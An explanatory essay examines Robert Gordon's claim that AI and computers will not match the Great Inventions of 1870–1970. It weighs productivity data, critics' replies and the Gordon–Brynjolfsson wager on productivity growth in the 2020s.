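# Robert Gordon's claim that AI will not match the great inventions of 1870–1970

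## What Gordon claimed and the history behind it

Robert J. Gordon is an American macroeconomist who argues that the fastest rise in living standards in American history is over and unlikely to be repeated. He attributes that rise to a group of late nineteenth-century technologies he calls the Great Inventions: electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water and plumbing, chemicals and medicines, and modern communication. He thinks computers have raised living standards less, and for a shorter time. Gordon holds a chair at Northwestern University and has been a research associate of the National Bureau of Economic Research since 1968. According to the profile printed with his research summary *Slower U.S. Growth in the Long- and Medium-Run* (2015), he has also served since 1978 on the bureau's committee that dates American recessions.

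Gordon made most of his case in three works. In *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions of the Past?* (2000), written at the height of the internet boom, he denied that the internet qualified as an industrial revolution. His working paper *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) placed the comparison in the context of seven centuries of growth and added a bleak forecast for incomes. The 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* covered the history at length, and *The end of economic growth* (2016) is an edited extract from it. In 2018 Gordon applied the argument to artificial intelligence, and he later bet that productivity growth would be slow in the 2020s.

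### Two measures of productivity

Labour productivity is output per hour worked, adjusted for inflation. It rises when people find better ways of doing things, but also when firms give each worker more equipment. Total factor productivity growth is the part of output growth that does not come from more labour, more capital or better-educated workers, and economists often treat it as a measure of innovation.

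The 2000 article (where total factor productivity goes by the name "multi-factor productivity") links the two with a short formula:

growth in output per hour = growth in total factor productivity + (1 − b) × growth in capital per hour

Here (1 − b) is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%. Gordon uses a typical value of one third. If capital per hour grows by 3% a year, output per hour grows by 1% a year without any innovation in how people use that capital.

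Gordon then applied the formula to the boom. Between the end of 1995 and the end of 1999, output per hour in American private business outside farming grew by 2.82% a year. He attributed 0.54 points of that to the business cycle, because firms add hours more slowly than output when demand surges. That left a trend of 2.28%, 0.81 points above the trend of 1972–95. Computers accounted for 0.62 points of the improvement. Of this, 0.33 points came from firms buying more computers, and the rest from faster progress in making computers and their chips. Gordon found no sign of the spillover that enthusiasts expected, in which computers would make the firms that used them more efficient. In the 88% of the private economy outside durable manufacturing, trend growth in total factor productivity had slowed.

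Gordon argued that so much investment yielded so little partly because computing power grows exponentially while human time does not grow at all. In 2000, his computer had 100 times the memory and 60 times the speed of his first one, bought in 1983, but he could not type or think any faster. Each further unit of computing power was therefore worth less to him than the one before. This is a good argument about machines that need a person at the keyboard, but it is much weaker for a machine that does the drafting or analysis by itself.

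### Three industrial revolutions

Gordon divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. In his 2012 paper, he dates the main inventions of the first (steam engines, cotton spinning and early railways) to 1750–1830. The second consists of the Great Inventions of 1870–1900 and their spin-offs, such as air conditioning, television and the interstate highways, which continued until about 1970. The third began around 1960 with commercial computers and peaked with the internet in the late 1990s.

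Gordon divides the Great Inventions into five groups. The first is electricity and everything that runs on it. The second is the internal combustion engine, which brought cars, aircraft, suburbs and supermarkets. The third is running water, indoor plumbing and central heating. The fourth, which he calls "rearranging molecules", covers petroleum, chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals. The fifth is communication and entertainment, from the telephone to radio and motion pictures. In 2000 he judged the internet-era economy by whether it equaled all five combined, which he admitted was a tough test. A technology could fail it and still be very important.

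Gordon's argument draws much of its persuasive power from his account of life before these inventions. In 1885, the average North Carolina housewife walked 148 miles a year while carrying 35 tons of water. City horses each dropped 20 to 50 pounds of manure a day. According to the book extract, no American household had electric wiring in 1880, but by 1940 nearly every urban home had it, 94% had water and sewer pipes, and 56% had a refrigerator. Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 years in 1870 to 72 in 1970.

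### Changes that could happen only once

Gordon's most distinctive claim, drawn from this history, is that many of the improvements "could only happen once". Travel speed is his favourite example. People moved at the pace of "the hoof and the sail" until about 1830, and by 1958 the Boeing 707 was carrying them at 550 miles an hour. Airliners now fly slightly slower, to save fuel. Indoor temperatures used to swing between freezing and stifling, but they settled at about 72 degrees Fahrenheit all year, which leaves no room for improvement. Similarly, the United States could go from about a quarter urban in 1870 to about three quarters urban in 1970 only once, and housewives could be freed from hauling water only once.

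Gordon's argument depends on the difference between the level of living standards and their growth rate. A family that gets a tap in 1910 is permanently better off, but the tap adds nothing to growth in 1911. For growth to continue at the same pace, another improvement of similar size has to follow each year.

Every invention happens only once, including those of the computer age, so this alone does not predict a slowdown. Gordon's own examples include the move from card catalogues to screens in the world's libraries. An economist in 1870 could have correctly pointed out that the telegraph had already cut the time needed to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes, and that nobody could make the same improvement again. This would have been useless as a forecast, because the largest gains of the next century came from electricity, engines and plumbing. Gordon himself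 warns against predicting an end to innovation and quotes four famous pessimists, starting with the Western Union memo of 1876 that dismissed the telephone. His conclusion therefore also depends on the premise that the improvements still available matter less than the ones already made, which he supports with the productivity record.

### The productivity record

The 2012 paper gives growth rates of output per hour for the whole American economy, government included.

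| Period | Growth in output per hour, % a year | Gordon's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 1891–1972 | 2.3 | The Great Inventions and their spin-offs |
| 1972–1996 | 1.4 | The spin-offs run out; computers are still a small part of the capital stock |
| 1996–2004 | 2.5 | The internet, the web and e-commerce |
| 2004–2012 | 1.3 | The gains from the internet fade |

In the computer era's best years, then, productivity grew slightly faster than it had on average during the era of the Great Inventions. But that growth lasted only eight years, compared with 81 for the earlier era.

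Gordon uses these rates to calculate how much the internet revival raised output per hour. In 2012 an hour of American work produced $53.90 of output, in 2005 prices. If productivity had kept to its 1972–96 trend, the figure would have been $49.60. The revival therefore raised output per hour by about 9%, which is roughly what eight years of growth at an extra 1.1 percentage points a year should produce. If productivity had instead kept to its faster 1948–72 trend, the figure would have been $83.20, or 68% above the $49.60. The revival thus made up $4.30 of the $33.60 gap between the two trends, or about 13%.

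The arithmetic is sound, but two choices lower the result. The first is the benchmark period, 1948–72, when growth was particularly fast at about 2.7% a year. If growth after 1972 had instead matched the 1891–1972 average of 2.3%, the figure for 2012 would be about $71, and the share recovered would rise to about a fifth. The second is to count only gains above the 1972–96 trend, which already includes any gains from computers before 1996. Gordon accepts that computers raised growth in those years. The 13% therefore measures only the revival after 1996 and understates computers' total contribution. Even with a generous correction, the gains of the computer era fall far short of closing the gap.

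The early part of the record fits Gordon's claim less well. In the book extract, output per hour grows by 1.8% a year in 1870–1920, 2.8% in 1920–70 and 1.7% after that. By this measure, the first half of his "special century" was barely better than the computer age. Gordon follows the economic historian Paul David in arguing that the gains were delayed. Thomas Edison opened his Manhattan power station in 1882, but the surge in productivity from electrified factories came in the early 1920s. Cars spread late too, from 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900 to 26.8 million three decades later. This explanation is plausible, and it keeps the link between the Great Inventions and the growth that followed. It also means that several disappointing decades are weak evidence that a technology is minor.

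Gordon's best evidence is for the period after 1970. According to him, total factor productivity has since grown at barely a third of its 1920–70 rate, so lower equipment purchases by firms and the levelling off of schooling cannot fully explain the slowdown. The data show when growth slowed, but Gordon infers the cause from the timing.

### Indoor toilets or everything since 2002

To make the comparison vivid, the 2012 paper offers a choice. Under option A you keep the electronics of 2002, including a Windows 98 laptop that can reach Amazon, and you keep running water and indoor toilets, but you may use nothing invented since. Under option B you get everything up to Facebook, Twitter and the iPad, and you give up running water and indoor toilets. You carry the water in and the waste out, and at 3am in the rain you walk to the outhouse. Gordon reports that audiences usually laugh, because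 A is so obviously better. (He adds that he has not tried it on a roomful of 15-year-olds.)

Kevin Kelly, a writer on technology, was not persuaded. *Economic returns from the internet*, a blog post on the dispute, quotes him as saying that "Option A is not obvious at all." On his blog, The Technium, he described farmers in a poor part of Yunnan, China, whose homes have no running water, grid electricity or toilets, not even outhouses. They all have mobile phones, which they charge from solar panels, and accounts on Chinese social networks.

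Kelly's farmers are a real counterexample to the idea that plumbing always comes first, but their example is better evidence of what things cost than of how much people value them. A farmer who owns a phone and no toilet may not have turned down the toilet, because a household can buy a phone by itself, while running water and sewers usually need pipes that serve a whole village, and someone has to pay for those.

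The deeper problem with the thought experiment is that it compares the value of keeping an old invention with the value of keeping some new ones, rather than how much each adds to growth. Farming would beat electricity in the same comparison, though it was thousands of years old when modern growth took off. American cities got most of their gains from plumbing between 1890 and 1930. By 2012, the toilets already in place were adding nothing to growth, while smartphones were adding something, even though they mattered much less than toilets.

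The comparison is also lopsided, because it sets an invention that took decades to spread against ten years of consumer gadgets, and anyone who picks A still keeps the computer, the spreadsheet and the web. It does show that a decade of popular devices can be worth less than one old utility. That is a useful corrective to hype, but it does not settle how much a new technology can add.

### The headwinds are a separate argument

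Gordon's gloomiest numbers come from what he calls headwinds rather than from his claim about inventions. Headwinds are forces other than innovation that hold back income growth, and the 2012 paper lists six: an ageing population, stalled education, rising inequality, globalisation, the cost of dealing with energy and climate, and household and government debt.

Gordon projects future growth through an "exercise in subtraction". He starts by assuming that innovation keeps output per person growing at 1.8% a year, as in 1987–2007. Retiring baby boomers lower this to 1.6%, and the plateau in education lowers it to 1.4%. Gordon then switches to the incomes of the bottom 99%. Inequality reduces their growth to 0.9%, globalisation to 0.7%, energy taxes to 0.5%, and debt repayment with higher taxes and lower benefits to 0.2%. Gordon says that he chose the last figure for "shock value", since it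 matches British growth between 1300 and 1700, and that the particular numbers do not matter.

The fall from 1.8% to 0.2% does not depend on innovation getting worse. Gordon makes the same point in a VoxEU column, *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth*, where he assumes that technology will keep advancing at about the pace of the previous four decades and attributes the slowdown to a list of headwinds that he had by then cut to four.

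Critics and admirers have often treated Gordon's arguments about unrepeatable changes and about headwinds as one, and the title of the 2012 paper, with its subtitle about faltering innovation, encourages this. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, distinguished them more clearly. ITIF's *Robert Gordon's Cassandra World* (2014) complained that his follow-up paper had little to do with economic growth and a great deal to do with taxes, transfers and inequality. That is a fair description of the later subtractions, and Gordon had conceded in 2012 that the final ones need not reduce GDP at all. The New York Review of Books also listed the unrepeatable changes and the headwinds as two sources of his pessimism. Greenstein (2016), reviewing *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* for Harvard Magazine, instead distinguished between a definitive history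 and a debatable forecast.

The Breakthrough Institute's *Is Economic Growth Coming to an End?* alleges an error in Gordon's growth rates since 1950, but those rates are for output per person, whereas the table above shows output per hour.

The two arguments overlap in their baseline, which assumes that technology will advance as it has since about 1970, and therefore that the pace of 1920–70 will not return. A new technology that restored that pace would refute this assumption even if the headwinds were all as strong as Gordon expects. Wages could also stagnate for most Americans during a productivity boom, but that would not support his view of inventions.

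### Do the statistics miss the digital economy?

A common objection to this record is that GDP leaves out much of the benefit of digital technology. People pay nothing to use a search engine or a video site, so little of the benefit is counted in output. Economists call the missing part consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they do pay. If consumer surplus has grown quickly enough, the real slowdown is smaller than the measured one.

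One of Gordon's replies in *Why Has Economic Growth Slowed When Innovation Appears to be Accelerating?* (2018) concerns timing. American productivity growth fell after 1970, recovered after 1996 and fell again after 2006. For measurement error to explain this, the statistics would have had to worsen enough to hide 1.11 percentage points of annual growth, then improve by 0.88 points, then worsen by 1.45. But statistical methods changed little over the period, and most of the changes were improvements.

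This rules out bad statistics as the explanation for the entire pattern. It is weaker against the narrower claim that free online services opened a new gap after 2006, because a new gap does not require any earlier zigzag. The importance of that gap depends on its size. In a 2017 survey that Gordon summarises, the economist Chad Syverson found that most estimates of the missing surplus would offset less than 0.1 points of the slowdown, though one plausible method gave 0.6 points. In 2016, David Byrne and colleagues found an error with the opposite effect. Official price indexes had long overstated the price of computer equipment and so understated output, but the United States made less of that equipment after 2004, so the error hid less growth than before. Correcting it makes the slowdown about 0.3 points worse. Even with Syverson's highest figure, combining the two corrections leaves roughly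 four fifths of the 1.45-point slowdown.

Gordon's other reply is that the Great Inventions also brought benefits that GDP never recorded. Electric light, washing machines, free radio and the end of hauling water were all worth far more to people than they paid. He does not estimate the total, but judges that these gains "would surely outweigh" those from free internet services. One comparison in the 2000 article supports him. Life expectancy at birth rose by 0.72% a year in 1900–50, three times as fast as the 0.24% a year in 1950–95, and GDP does not count the extra years of life as output in either period.

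That argument strongly supports the comparison between eras, but it doesn't show that the official figures are accurate today. Living standards could be rising faster than measured even if statisticians missed still more of the improvement in 1910. How much faster is unsettled, and the estimates in Syverson's survey differ by a factor of more than six.

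## Why Gordon expected AI to work gradually, and the optimists' replies

In his 2018 paper, Gordon also considered how four technologies (3-D printing, driverless vehicles, robots and artificial intelligence) might raise productivity over 25 years, a span he thought easier to forecast than 50 or 100. He expected their effect on productivity and jobs to be "gradual and evolutionary, not sudden and revolutionary". He gave 3-D printing little space, since it suits dental crowns and prototypes better than the 17 million vehicles carmakers produce each year.

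Gordon expected gradual change partly because AI had already been in use for a long time. He counted as AI the voice that answers a customer-service line, Amazon's book suggestions, and every booking on an airline's website. By that definition, AI had been replacing jobs for at least two decades, including those of most travel agents, and productivity growth had slowed anyway. His argument depends heavily on that definition, because the effects of older systems such as phone menus are poor evidence about software that can write the reply to a complaint.

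Gordon also argued that digital tools had transformed the office but had little effect on much of the rest of the economy. Card catalogues and mechanical calculators disappeared, but construction, mining and transport changed much less. Education and health care also changed less, and they suffer from what economists call Baumol's cost disease. A lesson takes about as many hours of teaching as it ever did, while teachers' pay has to keep up with pay elsewhere. If a technology speeds up only office work, the gains from it eventually run out.

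Gordon put no figure on "gradual", so his forecast is hard to prove wrong. A gradual change can also be large. By his own account, electricity took about four decades to transform factory productivity, and it then helped to produce the best half-century of productivity growth in American history.

Gordon still held this view in March 2025. "It's not going to be a revolution," he said of AI in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*, a radio report on his wager with the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson. He added that smartphones and apps were minor compared with having "trucks instead of horses" or aeroplanes instead of trains. He expected AI to make little difference to the whole economy because workplaces could hand over only a small share of their tasks to it.

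Suppose, for illustration, that AI can help with a fifth of all working hours and cuts the time those tasks take by a quarter. It then saves 5% of hours. Spread over ten years, that adds about half a percentage point a year to productivity growth, and growth gets no further boost after that. So Gordon's position is reasonable if AI stays roughly as it is. If AI keeps improving, the share of working hours it can help with and the time it saves on each task will both rise.

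### The 2018 examples, eight years on

Gordon's remarks on driverless taxis are the most outdated. He relied on a 2016 *Consumer Reports* evaluation that listed unmarked rural roads, parking lots and snow among the unsolved problems. In September 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California, 50% more than a year earlier, according to the state regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). That month Waymo also began opening to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought it to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*).

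It is unclear whether this raises productivity yet. In the third quarter, Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9% of their miles in California. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the Alphabet division that houses Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the same quarter on revenue of $372 million. The loss may come from expanding a service that will later be cheap, or from running one that will stay expensive.

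Gordon expected autonomous vehicles to replace long-distance truck drivers first, but driverless taxis came first. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, notes that Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, had covered 440,000 autonomous miles by June 2026. Waymo drives about 75 times that distance in California in a single quarter. Trucks may now be starting to catch up. Aurora has an agreement with the freight carrier Hirschbach for 500 vehicles, and FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reports that the builder is targeting a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026.

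Gordon's point about local deliveries has held up better. A driver who brings beer to a supermarket also unloads it, so a self-driving truck still needs someone to carry the crates. Developers have reason to start with highway driving, and in FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) the founder of Kodiak, one of Aurora's rivals, talks about prioritizing it.

Gordon described a game he called "find the robot", which he played in shops, restaurants, hospitals and building sites without finding one. He could now find one on the streets of Tampa, since a driverless taxi is a robot. He also cited a 2015 Pentagon contest in which the winning robot took 45 minutes to do chores that a person could finish in ten at most. The software has improved a good deal since. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, a 2026 review by Baily, Byrne and other economists at the Brookings Institution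 and the Federal Reserve, describes models that turn images and sensor readings into movements of a robot's joints. But people still do most of the work in the places where Gordon looked, so his general observation still holds.

The office examples are out of date in a different way, because AI now does another kind of work. In 2018 Gordon wrote of computers that searched for legal precedents. By early 2025 the law firm Wilson Sonsini was using AI to tailor cloud-service contracts, which a lawyer reviewed and finalised. The firm's head of innovation told Marketplace that supervising the system was like supervising a new recruit, and could slow the lawyers down at first. In customer service, Brynjolfsson found gains of up to 34% among agents who used a language model. Radiology has changed less. Gordon wrote that computers mostly worked alongside radiologists, and *Generative AI at the Crossroads*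 (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025), the longer first version of the review, still describes AI as an aid. It cites evidence that radiologists struggle to decide how far to trust AI.

Gordon's examples do not include programming, probably the occupation that generative AI has changed most. Programmers can now tell an agent to find a bug, edit the files and run the tests. In May 2026, 31% of job advertisements in the information sector mentioned AI or related skills, compared with 7% across all sectors. Baily and colleagues cite evidence that growth in demand for coders slowed noticeably after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

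That gap between 31% and 7% also supports Gordon. So does a 2025 analysis by Baily and colleagues of data from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its model Claude. Computer and mathematical occupations hold 3.4% of American jobs but accounted for 37% of the prompts, while the occupations that hold nearly 88% of jobs accounted for 32%. In a McKinsey survey from the same year, 80% of the firms that used generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. In 2018 Gordon had cited an earlier McKinsey poll in which executives put the gain from big data and analytics at less than 1% of revenue or costs.

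### Mokyr and 150 years of change in 50

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian and Gordon's colleague at Northwestern, argues that science and technology feed each other. Better instruments let scientists discover more, and engineers turn some of those discoveries into new technology, including better instruments. On this view, fast progress in research tools is a reason to expect more invention of every sort. Gordon quotes Mokyr as writing that breakthroughs could change life "in the foreseeable future" as much as it has changed in the century and a half since the Civil War.

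Gordon answers with arithmetic. He takes the foreseeable future to mean 50 years and measures change by productivity growth, which has averaged roughly 2% a year since 1865. At that rate output per hour grows by a factor of 1.02¹⁵⁰, or about 19.5, in 150 years. To fit the same increase into 50 years, the growth rate g has to satisfy

(1 + g)⁵⁰ = 1.02¹⁵⁰, so 1 + g = 1.02³ ≈ 1.061

That is about 6% a year. Output per hour grew 2.8% a year from 1920 to 1970, the best half-century on record, and so only quadrupled.

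The arithmetic is correct, and anyone who expects 6% growth for 50 years has a lot to explain. But Gordon chose both inputs himself. The sentence he quotes gives no number of years, and over a century the required rate falls to 3%, close to what the United States achieved in 1920–70. Mokyr was also writing about life, not output per hour. Productivity is an odd measure for Gordon to choose, since he insists elsewhere that the Great Inventions improved life far more than GDP recorded. In any case, AI could prove him wrong without coming near 6%, because a lasting return to 2.8% would be enough.

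### Brynjolfsson and McAfee on combining technologies

In their 2014 book *The Second Machine Age*, Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee argued more broadly that digital technologies keep getting better and cheaper, that copies cost next to nothing, and that inventors can combine the technologies. Each invention becomes a component for later ones, so inventing does not use up a limited stock of ideas. A robotaxi service, for example, combines cameras, digital maps, machine learning and the smartphone. Going from ten components to twenty more than quadruples the number of possible pairs, from 45 to 190.

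Gordon accepts that inventors are busy. American patents rose by 27.9% between 2006 and 2016, faster than in the decade before and much faster than the 1956–96 average of 17.4% a decade. Yet productivity growth fell to about 1% a year. This is a problem for the optimists, since most of those 190 pairs may be worthless and somebody has to find the useful ones. Brynjolfsson and McAfee's argument is a good reason to doubt that invention will run out, but a weaker reason to expect a boom at any particular time.

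Gordon also attacked the idea that AI would soon destroy jobs on a massive scale. His main target was a 2013 paper by the Oxford economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which he read as predicting that 47% of American jobs would disappear within 20 years. The economy had added 10.1 million jobs in the first four. Frey and Osborne had in fact estimated how many jobs were at high risk of automation, which is a more modest claim, and total employment can grow while machines take over particular occupations. Gordon was on firmer ground with individual cases. They gave airline pilots a 55% chance of automation, he pointed out, when regulators had not even begun to consider flights with one pilot. (He described this, too, as a forecast that 55% of the jobs would go.)

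### A light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope

Some kinds of technology raise growth for longer than others. Baily and colleagues use three old inventions to illustrate the differences.

The light bulb made workers more productive by letting them see better. If such an invention raises output per hour by 10% and takes ten years to reach every workplace, growth is about one percentage point higher for those ten years. Growth then drops back, but output per hour stays 10% higher. In 2018 Gordon described the internet in much the same way, and he then dated its boost to growth to 1996–2006.

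The dynamo, which turns mechanical energy into electricity, was a general-purpose technology, meaning that people used it widely, it kept improving, and it prompted many further inventions. Factory owners first used wires and motors to replace the belts that carried power from a steam engine. Later they found that machines with their own motors could stand anywhere, so they redesigned their factories. The boost to growth from each follow-on improvement fades, as it did with the light bulb, but the boosts overlap, so growth stays high for longer.

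The microscope was an invention in the method of invention, meaning that it made research more productive. It could therefore raise growth for as long as people kept using it to discover things.

Baily and colleagues concluded in 2025 that generative AI has the characteristics of both a dynamo and a microscope. The strongest part of their case is the evidence that it keeps improving. Better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024. Hardware got cheaper too. A $349 graphics chip delivered 0.3 trillion operations a second in 2007, and a $299 chip delivered 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of computing fell by a factor of nearly 60. They cite coding agents and ChatGPT as follow-on inventions, the latter because it let ordinary people use models that had previously required some programming.

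They found wide adoption the hardest of the three tests to pass, and the newer figures are still mixed. A Census Bureau survey found that about 17% of American firms used AI in March 2026, while McKinsey put the share at 88% in November 2025. Baily and colleagues attribute most of the difference to firm size, because large corporations dominate McKinsey's sample but are rare in the Census Bureau's. Half of American workers had used AI at work by the end of 2025, but only 13% used it daily.

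The evidence for the microscope is weaker than their verdict suggests. They show that scientists' share of Claude use is about seven times their share of employment, and that on earnings calls, about 60 public companies a quarter mention AI in connection with research. Both figures measure use rather than discoveries. They also cite a rise of about 50% in AI-related patents, but most of it came in 2018–19, before ChatGPT, and a patent on AI doesn't show that AI helped anyone invent something. In a footnote to the 2025 version, they explain that they removed a well-known study of AI in materials science after its author's university questioned it, and that credible evidence on research efficiency was still needed.

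Their 2026 abstract reports "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is both kinds of technology, while the conclusion reports "strong evidence" that it has the potential to be both. They expect a noteworthy rise in labour productivity, though its size and timing could vary widely. Gordon could accept much of this. In 2018 he drew on work by Paul Beaudry and colleagues that treats computing itself as a general-purpose technology, one that matured around 2000, and computing's productivity boom still ended after about a decade.

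One of the five headwinds in the 2026 review fits Gordon's argument particularly well. Recent productivity growth already includes the gains from earlier software and machine learning, so if those gains are fading, generative AI has to replace them before it can raise the trend. Another headwind is delay. Engineers had worked out the fundamentals of modern computing by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came about fifty years later.

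### Are ideas getting harder to find?

Gordon's best explanation for why patents and productivity had diverged comes from Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who measured how much research it takes to keep a technology advancing. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years for decades, but by their count the industry needs 15 times as many researchers to sustain that pace as it did in the 1970s. They also found that each researcher's contribution to progress had fallen sharply in agriculture and medicine.

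AI could offset this by making each researcher more productive, or by doing the research itself. Early attempts were unimpressive. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* describes The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that could produce a paper for as little as $15. When outside researchers tested it, 42% of its experiments failed because of coding errors. That result is now badly out of date. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. This also makes it harder to maintain the view, held by some of the sceptics in the Baily review, that the models have only a "bag of heuristics" and no grasp of underlying structure.

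Some ideas in mathematics have become much easier to find. This is strong evidence that research productivity does not have to fall, but it does not yet reverse the trend that Bloom and colleagues measured. A mathematician can check a proof without building anything, but a better chip needs a factory that can make it, a new crop has to grow, and a drug has to go through trials in patients. The test is whether chip companies and drug developers start getting more improvement from each researcher, and how soon the products reach the market.

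### Frey's verification tax

Frey, whose work on automation Gordon had treated as alarmist, now thinks AI will disappoint. *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey 2026) argues that the economy would be lucky to get even another short boom like that of the late 1990s. Computers made it faster to calculate and find information, and people could usually rely on the results, since a spreadsheet may contain a wrong number but does its arithmetic correctly. Generative AI produces the work itself and can make convincing mistakes, so someone with expert knowledge has to check it. Frey calls the time this takes the "verification tax" and defines the net gain as the time saved on the draft minus that tax.

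His examples fit the idea. An AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support staff by 14% on average, in standardised work where mistakes are easy to spot. Experienced programmers working on their own projects took 19% longer with AI, partly because they spent time reviewing and correcting its output. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for a court filing with invented citations, which the opposing lawyers found before the firm did.

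The programming result is the weakest of these as a guide to the present, because the trial used tools from early 2025 and coding agents have improved greatly since. Frey also compares the work of checking AI with that of checking a spreadsheet, but a junior colleague is often the better comparison. Partners at law firms, for example, already review what their associates write. AI adds to this work only where its drafts need more checking than a person's would, and a programmer can have the computer run many of the checks. Even if checking takes a lot of time, that does not show that AI will do less than computers did, unless one also knows how much time AI saves before the checking is counted.

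Driverless taxis suggest another way around the problem. Their mistakes can kill someone, yet no human approves each turn. Hubbard reports that Waymo's remote staff stepped in about four times per 100 rides in California in the third quarter of 2026. The company and its regulators judge the system by its record over millions of miles, and people handle the exceptions. Law, medicine and finance have no equivalent yet for most AI output. Frey wants them to build one, with audit trails and clear standards of diligence, but he expects courts, insurers and professional bodies to move much more slowly than the companies releasing the models.

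## The bet on productivity in the 2020s

Gordon never put a figure on "gradual", but he accepted one for the 2020s in a wager with Brynjolfsson, registered on Long Bets, a website for public predictions. McAfee's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started* (2026) quotes the terms. Brynjolfsson wins if labour productivity in private American business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stakes are $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that "it's more of a reputational bet".

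The bet's terms do not mention AI. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity grows fast enough for any reason, and he loses if AI does a great deal of good but something else holds productivity down.

Gordon argued that productivity had grown by only 1.1% a year in the 2010s, so growth would have to speed up by more than 60%. Brynjolfsson answered that AI was a general-purpose technology that already affected almost every industry and made discovery faster. He warned that the gains would take time to appear, and that measured productivity might even fall first.

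The threshold looks less demanding now. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released in August, puts productivity growth at 1.5% a year between the end of 2007 and the end of 2019. Syverson (2026) also gives about 1.5% for the 2010s. Growth needed to rise by only a fifth from that rate to reach the threshold. The average since 1947 is 2.1%, so Brynjolfsson could win even if productivity grew more slowly in the 2020s than its post-war average.

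### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson expected a late rise because of his work with Daniel Rock and Syverson. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), they began with the puzzle of why productivity growth was weak while new technologies looked astonishing. Gordon's explanation, as Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) note, is that the boost from computers was a one-off. The productivity J-curve is a different explanation, in which firms have to redesign their organisation, train workers and change their processes before the gains show up in output (summarised in ICLE's *AI Productivity and Labor*, 2026).

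A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who make 100 units a day. For a year, it takes five of them off production to reorganise the work around a new AI system. The firm makes 95 units with the same number of paid hours, so its measured productivity falls by 5%. The five employees create valuable new routines and skills, but the statistics mostly do not count these as output. The next year they go back to production, everyone is 10% more productive than before the reorganisation, and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity rises by nearly 16% that year, although the improvement over the old way of working is 10%.

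The statistics therefore understate progress at first and overstate it later. The dip is shallower across a whole economy because firms reorganise at different times, and it may look like slow growth rather than a fall.

The weakness of the theory is that a technology in the dip looks the same as one that will never raise productivity. ICLE notes that flat productivity fits both. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, as saying "Maybe not" about whether AI would follow a J-curve. The bet partly addresses this uncertainty by setting a deadline.

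But supporters can also fit more than one curve to the same data. Rock told McAfee that the AI now showing up in the statistics is probably the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to appear in them. On that view, the economy could be gaining from one kind of AI while it pays the start-up costs of another. This may well be true, but two overlapping curves can fit almost any growth rate.

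### The record so far

Brynjolfsson is well ahead. Productivity in nonfarm business grew by 2.1% a year from the fourth quarter of 2019 to the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August release. Output grew by 2.5% a year and hours worked by 0.4%. In the third quarter of 2026, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) reports that second-quarter growth was revised from 1.4% to 2.1%. The new quarter and the revision together raise the average since the end of 2019 to about 2.2% a year.

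For Brynjolfsson to win, output per hour has to rise by a factor of more than 1.018¹⁰, or about 1.195, over the ten years. Growth of 2.2% over the first six and three-quarter years has already raised it by a factor of about 1.158. The increase still needed is

1.195 ÷ 1.158 ≈ 1.032

or 3.2% over the remaining three and a quarter years. Gordon therefore wins only if growth averages about 1.0% a year or less from now until the end of 2029. Even the 1.1% he cited for the 2010s would leave him narrowly behind.

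Revisions could still make the bet closer. In March 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, and left output unchanged. Together with a new quarter of data, this raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2%. An equal change in the other direction would let Gordon win with growth of up to about 1.4% a year, close to the pace of 2007–19.

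Figures for single years are less reliable. The official estimate of productivity growth in 2024 was 2.7% in March 2025 and is now 3.0%. In February 2026, Brynjolfsson estimated growth in 2025 at roughly 2.7%, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics' August figure is 2.1%. Quarterly figures are even less reliable, and in 2025 they ranged from −0.9% to 5.2% at annual rates. The 3.6% for the latest quarter is therefore weak evidence that a boom is coming. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

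### Gordon's concession

In May 2026 Gordon said he was "clearly going to lose" the bet, according to a summary of a Bloomberg report in *Technology & innovation*, a news digest from the staffing company Kelly Services. He also estimated that about a third of American white-collar jobs would be transformed or eliminated within five years.

The jobs estimate is surprising from an economist who had said a year earlier that AI was "not going to be a revolution". How surprising it is depends on what "transformed" means, since the word might cover both an accountant who does the same audits with new software and one whose firm no longer needs an accountant. Even so, transforming a third of white-collar jobs in five years would be a faster change than "gradual and evolutionary" suggests.

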